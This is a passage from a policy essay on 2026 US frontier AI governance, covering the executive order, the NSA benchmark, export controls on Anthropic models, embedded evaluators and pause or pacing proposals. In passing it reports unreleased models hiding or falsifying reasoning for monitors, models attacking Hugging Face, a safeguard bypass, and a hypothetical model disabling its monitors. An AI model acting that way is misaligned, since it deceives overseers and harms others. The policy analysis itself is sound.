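The order that emerged was much lighter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 20 May described a draft under which companies would voluntarily share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Trump was due to sign it the next day in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that industry had complained of overregulation. On 2 June, without a ceremony, he signed a version that Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls "nearly identical", except that the government would get up to 30 days instead of at least 90.

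The cut from 90 days to 30 is smaller than it looks, because the two periods end at different points. The draft counted back from a model's public release, while the signed order counts back from its release to "trusted partners", such as banks and utilities that get early access to strengthen their defences. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) also notes this difference. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for at least nine weeks before the company released a model of the same class to the public. With a partner stage that long, officials could have access for about 93 days before the public did, compared with 37 days if the partner stage lasted one week.

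| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing | 44 |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order | 56 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department suspends foreign access to two Anthropic models | 66 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the suspension | 84 |
| 4 August | The White House shows companies the finished testing framework | 119 |

Eight weeks is fast for a government, though the true delay was a little longer because Anthropic had been talking to officials before its announcement. Raul Brens Jr., one of the experts in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), asks whether slower institutions can prepare for a dangerous model in 30 days if the fastest rulemaking took about 60.

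The administration moved quickly largely because it used an executive order, which a president can sign without a vote in Congress. Such an order cannot create new legal duties for companies or appropriate money. Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", referring to the Biden-era rules that Trump had revoked.

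### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives three departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models qualify. Developers may then offer the government access. The order states that none of this authorizes compulsory licensing.

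The NSA was a sensible choice in that few public bodies employ people who can judge an advanced attack. But the agency also breaks into foreign computers, and Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council expects the benchmark to give the government "a significant intelligence advantage". The agency's own reasons for wanting to see these models may therefore not match the public's interest in having flaws repaired. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the director's discretion a "dangerous precedent" that the government could turn against companies it is fighting. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

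It makes sense to classify such a benchmark, because a company could train its model to the test, and the test might itself reveal methods of attack. But classification also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is in the right place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already hold clearances and take no money from AI developers, check the evaluations, while the agencies still make the final decision. This would take some time but would not require publishing the test.

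Unlike the benchmark, the framework for companies did not need to be secret, and the order did not classify it. The White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline but would not publish the framework. One official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean" officials will broadcast them (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, staff showed the document to selected companies, which could not photograph it and relied on memory afterwards.

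Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people at that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, one person paraphrased the government's definition as "You know when you're making a new" frontier model.

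The framework excludes open models, even though early government review is most valuable for them because nobody can recall an open model after release. The exclusion may be tolerable while open models lag behind closed ones, since defenders then have some time to fix their software. But if an open developer reached the frontier first, the framework would not provide for any government review of its model.

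Companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but it is unknown how many have used it. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participants. Because of the secrecy, firms that were not at the meeting may not volunteer for a process they know nothing about, as Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) points out. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) details the complaint in a lawsuit that critics brought against federal agencies over the framework in early September. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework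 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The order's defenders include Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council, who thinks voluntary review lets the government understand new risks without handing the lead to China and is far better than compulsory preclearance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also welcomed the order. Even a vague official process is better for a developer with a worrying model than having to invent one, as Anthropic had just done.

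### Switching a model off

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a publicly available counterpart, Fable 5, on 9 June, a week after the order and eight weeks before the framework existed. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter suspending access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said it could comply in time only by turning both models off for all customers.

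Anthropic said officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, though the letter "did not provide specific details" (Fortune, 2026). The company called the technique narrow and no more dangerous than what other models on the market allowed. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government published neither the letter nor its reasons.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the letter's legal basis was probably a 2018 export control law, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but had never imposed one this broad on an AI model. Because the law concerns exports, the letter barred people by nationality, which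 has little to do with whether a user is likely to attack anyone. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, it also cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find flaws in their own critical systems.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to work with the government on standards and releases for future models. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) describes the result as an "ad hoc licensing regime". That is a fair description of what happened to Anthropic. The episode also makes the word "voluntary" in the June order less reassuring, because a company that declines a review now knows that the government can impose similar controls on it with one letter.

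The episode shows that the government could stop a released model within days, but not precisely or in public. A power designed for such cases might let officials order a company to fix a bypass by a deadline while security teams kept their access, and would give the company a way to contest the evidence. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes the lack of rules for how the government could switch such a model off. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

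### What a regulator needs

A regulator needs at least six things to judge a model and act on that judgement. The table shows what the federal government had when Anthropic made its announcement and what it has now.

| Tool | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand information | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models |
| Access to the model | By agreement with some companies | By agreement, for up to 30 days before release to partners |
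| Valid tests | Some, at a testing centre in the Commerce Department | Also a classified benchmark, for hacking only |
| Technical staff and budget | Small | No new money from the order |
| Incident data | No federal duty to report | Requests from the president's task force, but no statute |
| Power to block or recall | Export controls | Export controls, plus the threat of using them again |

In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck attributes the lack of legal power to the Constitution's separation of powers. He calls voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". He may be right that the president can't force companies to hand over models without Congress, but the president can probably require them to share information. Biden's 2023 order used the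 Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. If that order had still been in force, officials would have had a claim to such results whether or not Anthropic chose to share them.

The missing incident data mattered within weeks. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, while officials were still drafting the framework, and the final version, as Axios' sources described it, had no process for companies to report such events publicly. The order did create a clearinghouse at the Treasury to collect software flaws and coordinate their repair. That addresses a bottleneck, because discovering 10,000 flaws protects nobody until somebody fixes them. But a list of software flaws doesn't record what AI models have done. Sara Ann Brackett of the Atlantic Council also notes that the existing national database of flaws has a historically large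 backlog, and that two agencies duplicate each other's work on it.

### People and money

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. The order gives several tasks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose staff and funding Trump had earlier cut. It also relies on the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme for technical specialists that had brought in ten people by late May.

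The government already had a body for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it could examine major new models before and after release. The order gives it no role. CAISI had just announced new testing agreements when it had to take the announcement down because the White House was still working on the order, a source told Axios. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser on AI, warns that companies may now be unsure which agency to deal with.

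CAISI is also small. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, a tenth of the value of the free use that Anthropic offered its partners for a single model. The UK's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on the same tests because it had tracked hacking ability since 2023, and a government has to start that kind of record before an alarming model arrives.

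Despite its funding, the British institute has no legal powers. It tests models before release because developers let it, and it cannot block a release. Its advantages over CAISI are its continuity and its published results, which others can use, as Epoch AI did to build its index.

### What a test can settle

A model's ability to hack is relatively easy to test because the attack happens on a computer, and testers can run a realistic copy of the target on another. Its ability to help someone make biological weapons is much harder to test, because a model may answer every virology exam question and still be little help to someone who cannot keep cells alive in a dish.

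Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the kind of study that Casado's marginal-risk test requires. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the steps scientists take to build a virus from genetic material. The novices were randomly assigned to two groups, one that could use the AI models of the time and one that had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within the range of chance.

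That is better evidence than any benchmark score, and it counts against the fear that the models of mid-2025 had already made novices dangerous. But it doesn't show that the models were no help. Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other. The study would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Across all the tasks pooled, the estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from moderately less likely to more than twice as likely.

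The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The paper appeared in February 2026, about half a year after the experiment, and by December the models it tested were about eighteen months old. The results may not hold for newer models, and repeating the trial for each one is impractical. The trial ran from June to August, so a repeat would not fit into a 30-day review even if the laboratory and volunteers were ready on the first day.

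A regulator has to decide about a danger like this on incomplete evidence, whatever its budget. It can repeat the trial every year or so to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people manage to do in a laboratory, and rely on the cheaper tests in between. It also needs a rule for what to do when a test neither finds a danger nor rules one out. The June order covers only hacking, so it does not address this problem.

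### Models that never leave the company

Most rules on frontier models start to apply when a company is about to release one, so they don't apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use. The June order's 30-day period ends when a company releases a model to partners, and at the August meeting officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources, suggests that this case is becoming more common. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and the sources said these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released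 safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to call a reporter. But public facts support part of the account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased OpenAI models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic conceded the main point in its reply to Axios, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

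A rule tied to release can therefore lead officials to examine the models a company already considers safe enough to sell and miss the ones that frighten its own staff. It also gives companies a slight incentive not to release a model. Lawmakers could avoid this by tying review to the amount of computing used in training, to a worrying test result, or to the first time a company uses a model on its own systems. California's SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by requiring confidential summaries of the risks of internal use.

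If reviews were triggered earlier, a centre with $10 million a year could not examine every model, because developers train many experimental models and discard most of them. Regular visits to the company would be more practical than a separate review of each model.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 the two companies voluntarily began to admit outsiders. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

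OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has agreed the scope of its work with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors can do work that public bodies currently cannot. They are present before release and have the technical skill, and METR's staff at Anthropic can see far more than an official who gets a finished model for 30 days. They also have a broader right to publish than bank examiners, whose reports are confidential. If the arrangements last, the assessors may produce the first regular outside account of how frontier companies use their own models.

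AI assessors lack the legal authority of bank examiners. A bank can't choose its examiners, limit what they look at or send them away, and the agency behind them can order the bank to change its practices. AI companies admit assessors voluntarily. OpenAI negotiates what they examine, and either company could end its arrangement when the contract allows. An assessor that wants to be invited back, or admitted by another company, has a reason to be tactful. METR can compare the two companies because it works with both, but much of what outsiders know would then depend on one small nonprofit staying on good terms with the firms it examines.

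Public inspectors can fail too. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, and the Fed's own review concluded that they had not pushed hard enough to get the problems fixed. Their access and expertise were of little use without a willingness to give orders. ARI's *After Mythos* similarly argues that Anthropic's restraint in April was commendable but is not a system of governance, because the next developer may choose differently.

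A legislature could build on these arrangements by giving the assessors a right of entry and a public agency to report to, as California's AB 1 would do in part. For now, if METR's staff found that a model inside Anthropic was disabling its own monitors, they could warn the managers and publish their findings, but they could not order anyone to shut the model down.

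## Calls to stop or slow AI, and the case against halting it

An assessor inside an AI company can report a danger but cannot give the company more time to deal with it. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and, more recently, some AI executives have asked for that time. Some want to slow the development of more capable models, and others want to stop it. Opponents often argue against all of them, and against people who only want safety rules, as if they had all asked for a halt.

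### A pause, pacing and ordinary regulation

Suppose a company has just finished training a model. Under ordinary safety regulation, it must test the model and report the results before release, but it can start training a successor immediately. Under pacing, the law limits how fast it can build the successor, for example by capping the share of its chips it can use for research, or by making it wait some months before using the new model to help design the next one. Under a pause, it cannot train the successor until a date passes or a condition is met.

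A safety standard that nobody can meet works as a pause, and so does a pacing limit of zero. But a halt needs much stronger evidence than a testing requirement, because it gives up all the benefits the next models would have brought. Its supporters have to show that further progress is very dangerous and that the extra time would make it less so.

### What the main calls asked for

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Companies could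 have kept selling and improving existing systems. No leading lab paused, and Musk launched a new lab, xAI, that year.

The institute's second call, in October 2025, was narrower but had no time limit. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people outside the field, such as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The one-sentence statement did not specify a compute threshold or who would judge whether scientists agreed.

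Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for something different on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
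2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which worried him because a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly might take over much of the internet. He feared this could become possible within 6 to 12 months. He thought the 2023 pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He argued that even an extra year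 or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

Other executives agreed quickly, but in general terms. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had postponed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. Newsweek reports that in December Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments would need to define the safe frontier in law in 2027.

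None of these September statements specified a rate or a date. The only step Anthropic took by itself was to admit evaluators, which does not directly slow AI development, though nobody could verify a slowdown without something like it. The White House accord that Amodei and Musk signed 17 days later set no limit on speed either.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting Amodei set the pace. His company, Anthropic, was ahead in the race, newly profitable and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leader in a race benefits from a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current positions. This conflict of interest is a good reason to have somebody else write the limits, but it does not show that limits are unnecessary.

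### The case against a halt

The most straightforward objection to a halt is that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei himself makes this argument. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

As a rough calculation, suppose a year's delay would postpone treatments that would have saved a million lives, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would kill all eight billion people. The delay would then be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. So the argument from lost benefits is decisive only if a delay would hardly reduce the risk, or if, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, restrictions on AI would increase it. Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, so both sides rely on judgement.

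House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that "we cannot have a moratorium", because "then we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. But if American companies slowed down by choice, China would gain on them just as fast as if the government had ordered it.

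The China argument limits how long a country can pause alone, but it does not rule out every pause. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. It thinks the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's best models stopped improving. On those figures, a six-month pause would shrink the lead without ending it, while a permanent ban would give China the lead unless China adopted one too. Amodei shares Johnson's worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says he wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on technology. He also welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

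President Trump called the danger of AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The June export controls on Anthropic's models showed that it did have some power, but calling the danger a hoax gives officials no guidance on when to use it.

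Dean Ball has raised the two remaining objections, which concern definition and power. In late 2025, he debated whether to ban superintelligence with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, on the podcast Doom Debates. Ball argued that nobody has defined superintelligence in a way that would work in a statute. A broad definition could forbid a system that would only discover new drugs, and a narrow one would encourage companies to build something just outside it. Inspectors would also have to verify, in every country with enough chips, that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model.

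Ball argues that the ban would concentrate power, which he considers a danger in its own right. Lifting the ban would require proof that superintelligence is safe, and to get that proof, somebody would presumably have to build superintelligence or at least approach it. Governments would then authorise one institution to do so, giving it a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball's 2026 warnings about secret government testing of models come from the same concern.

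### Tegmark's reply

Tegmark answered that a law does not have to name a forbidden technology. American drug law requires a company to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, without listing future medicines that companies may not invent. Under a similar rule for AI, legislators would set safety standards, and developers would have to show that their systems met them. Nobody could lawfully build a superintelligent system without showing that it would stay under human control, even if the law did not define superintelligence.

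This deals with much of the definition problem. The law would still have to specify which systems need approval, but it could use a rough compute threshold, as existing laws do. The comparison with drugs is weaker on timing. A drug company can test a new compound on a few dozen volunteers, and any harm is limited to them. The AI break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, so approval before sale would have come too late. An agency would have to approve the training itself, before there is a finished model to examine.

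Tegmark's rule also does not resolve most of Ball's worry about power, because the agency that decides what counts as proof would control the industry. Developers cannot prove with today's tests that their models are safe, so a strict standard would stop all development above the threshold until the science improved, which is close to what the 2025 statement asked for. A looser standard, such as an independent judgement that the risk is below a stated level, would allow development to continue, but the result would depend heavily on who made the judgement.

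Many people who want early regulation also reject a halt. None of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues proposed would stop companies from building models, and California's SB 53 does not limit how capable a model may be. In his November essay, Amodei describes stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", although he adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. In the same essay, he calls for legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement and pacing of the frontier. Johnson's objection to a moratorium therefore does not apply to most of what legislators have been asked to pass.

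### Economic models of going slower

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy in which many industries can adopt a productive new technology that may turn out to cause a disaster. Society learns about the risk over time, and an industry that has adopted the technology may be unable to abandon it after a disaster, so waiting is valuable. In the model, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster as society grows more confident that the technology is safe.

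Surprisingly, they find that if the possible damage is large and rises with a technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because more is at stake if it proves dangerous. Unregulated firms adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the damage.

Joshua Gans came to nearly the opposite recommendation in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). If people discover harms mainly by using AI, delaying adoption also delays their discovery. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can later stop using the technology.

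The two papers disagree mainly about where evidence comes from. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo allow for both sources, and look for a rule that works well even if the regulator does not know how the company learns. They assume that:

- the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a larger scale increases the benefit or the harm
- nobody can reduce the scale once it has grown
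- the company knows at least as much as the regulator
- the company is more willing to gamble than society is, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain
- the regulator can see the scale and enforce a limit on it

The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. Below that cap, the company pays no tax and needs no permission. The cap changes as evidence arrives.

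This rule gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows, so the regulator does not need to find out. In the worst case, the company knows nothing extra and goes up to the limit, and society does as well as the regulator could have done alone. If the company stays below the limit, it has a reason to be careful, and society has an even stronger reason to want that care because it is less willing to gamble than the company.

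Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology grows in a finite number of steps, this is the only rule that provides that guarantee and that a regulator would never later want to replace. This matters because companies plan around rules they expect to last. A regulator that threatened a tougher rule might be tempted to abandon it once the company had scaled up.

### A small numerical path

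This example uses invented numbers. A company can scale a technology to any level from 0 to 10 over two years. The technology has a 70% chance of being beneficial, in which case each unit of scale is worth 1 a year to society. If it is harmful, each unit causes 2 a year in damage, and the company bears half of that. Whether it is beneficial or harmful becomes clear only in the second year, and only if the technology is running at level 1 or above.

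Before anyone knows the truth, a unit is worth an average of 0.1 a year to society (0.7 minus 0.6) and 0.4 to the company (0.7 minus 0.3). Without a limit, the company goes straight to level 10, where its expected gain over the two years is 8, compared with 7.1 if it starts at level 1 and waits for the evidence.

| Policy | Level in year 1 | Level in year 2 | Expected benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
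| No limit | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Halt until the technology is shown to be safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-year pause, then a trial at level 1 | 0 | 10 if beneficial, 1 if harmful | 6.4 |
| Adaptive speed limit | 1 | 10 if beneficial, 1 if harmful | 6.5 |

Under the speed limit, the expected gain in the first year is 0.1. The second year has a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 2, for an expected gain of 6.4. The unconditional halt does worst because it never ends. Nobody uses the technology, so the evidence needed to lift the halt never appears.

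Now suppose the company privately discovers the truth at the start. If the technology is harmful, the company loses money on every unit and stays at 0, even though the limit allows 1. If the technology is beneficial, the company goes to 1 and then to 10. Society's expected benefit rises to 7.7, so the company's private knowledge makes everyone better off without the regulator having to ask for it.

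The best limit for the first year becomes 0, with an expected benefit of 7, if the evidence appears in the second year even when nobody uses the technology, for example because safety researchers find it in the laboratory. A pause is the right speed limit when waiting alone produces the evidence. Its supporters therefore need to explain what researchers would learn during it, and Amodei complained that the 2023 letter did not. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider that letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling.

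### Rivals and measurement

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has one company and no rival country, so nobody else moves ahead while the company waits. It also represents technology as a single level that the regulator can see. AI capability has no such scale, and developers may know about an unreleased model long before officials do. The model leaves out lobbying and mistakes about what society values. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not settle where to set the limits, who should decide them or how to enforce them.

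*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models three labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. Under a common limit on research, chosen to serve the labs' joint interests, the same progress takes 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%.

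If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. Making every lab spend a quarter of its computing on safety, without limiting its speed, reduces the risk only to 53.6%. On these assumptions, pacing achieves much more than a safety requirement, but that result depends heavily on them. The 18 months and the 75% are the AI Futures Project's own judgements, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to ungrounded probabilities applies fully to them. The result that a lone lab achieves little depends less on the exact figures, and it is consistent with the companies' own explanations for loosening their pledges.

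A second paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), models pressure from a rival country as a deadline. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no stage of progress by more than a year. In Gan's scenario, safety research must cut the final model's risk by a factor of 57 to meet the ceiling. Even with every chip devoted to safety, this takes 17.2 months at the assumed productivity, which nobody has measured. The deadline allows 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

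Gan also shows why an early pause might lose less time than it seems to. The lab's stock of chips quadruples in a year, so if it starts its research a year late, it can follow the original schedule with one eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Some danger remains during a pause because the models already in use keep running.

What officials would have to check differs a great deal between proposals, as Gan sets out:

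| Limit | What a regulator must be able to observe |
|---|---|
| Pause on new capabilities | That no computing is used to train or improve models |
| Minimum shares of computing for customers and safety | How the company classifies its computing |
| Delay before new models can do AI research | Which model the researchers are using |
| Ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

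Officials with access to a company's records and data centres could check the first three. The ceiling is closest to what people care about, but no instrument can measure it.

### Bills to ban, pause or pace AI

The strictest recent proposal in the US Congress is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders presented on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By contrast, the 2025 statement would have let scientists and the public lift its prohibition. A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would instead let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

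California legislators introduced a pause bill and a pacing bill on 7 December. Mowshowitz describes SB 11 as an outright moratorium. It appears to be state senator Jerry McNerney's proposal, which The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes as a temporary pause on recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also calls the moratorium temporary. Such a pause is narrower than the one proposed in 2023, because companies could still train models by other means. But AI already writes much of the leading companies' code, so legislators would have to decide when ordinary programming help becomes self-improvement.

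SB 27, by state senator Josh Becker, is a pacing bill. The most detailed account is Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*. They work with the AI Futures Project, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they also list its faults at length. The main limits would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. From 1 April 2027, the bill would limit them in two ways:

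- A cap on the percentage of their computing that they may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- A waiting period after a model's last change. During it, the company may test the model and sell access to it, but may not use it to automate research on its successors.

The bill leaves both numbers blank. If the cap were 40%, for example, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 of them for research. If it doubled its chips, it could use 800,000, so a fixed percentage slows growth without stopping it. In Gan's racing model, cutting research from 50% to 25% of computing delays the final stage from 18 months to only about 22. To have a larger effect, the state would need to set a very low cap or keep tightening it. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Cal OES would adjust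 the caps quarterly.

From July 2027, Cal OES could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety. Companies would publish monthly reports on their models' abilities and their use of computing, including staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. This resembles an adaptive speed limit, since officials would change the rules as evidence came in. But SB 27 mostly restricts the inputs to AI development, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit applies to the technology itself, so a company that found a more efficient training method could advance faster under SB 27 within the same cap.

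Lifland and colleagues worry most about a gap of that kind. Models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations are exempt. Algorithms improve so fast that a new exempt model may already outperform the older, larger one that the waiting period would leave researchers with. A company could therefore do its research with small models without breaking the law. It could also let a start-up do the research with its newest model and then buy the results. Independent checks of the reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Fines could reach the greater of $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue for each violation each day, but the state would first have to discover the violation.

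They estimate that the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain about a year. They also fear it would come too late, because one of them thinks AI is as likely as not to surpass human AI researchers by May 2027. Their organisation's earlier scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred, so that date may well be too early. California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, and an April start would require a two-thirds vote in both houses.

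Supporters of SB 27 respond to the argument about racing by saying that the bill binds every large developer at once. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said companies neglect basic safety practices because they will not "risk falling behind". The bill addresses competition among companies in San Francisco but not from a laboratory in Beijing, and it contains nothing like Amodei's third step, which a state could not negotiate anyway.

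Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he would not have a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the risk is worth taking because self-improving AI could be less than a year away. He reports that some OpenAI employees support the bill, while another has mixed feelings about capping computing by percentage. The bill could also conflict with the federal draft that would override state rules, according to Newsweek. Congress might therefore cancel California's speed limits before officials learned whether they worked.

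## Congress and what a regulatory framework would need

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, so Congress can cancel state rules such as California's proposed speed limits, which is called preemption. States have passed the only binding American laws on frontier models, so preemption without a federal replacement would leave the country with none.

### Three attempts to override the states

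In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate leaders made this moratorium a condition for receiving broadband money, and a deal to shorten it to five years failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The bill contained no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

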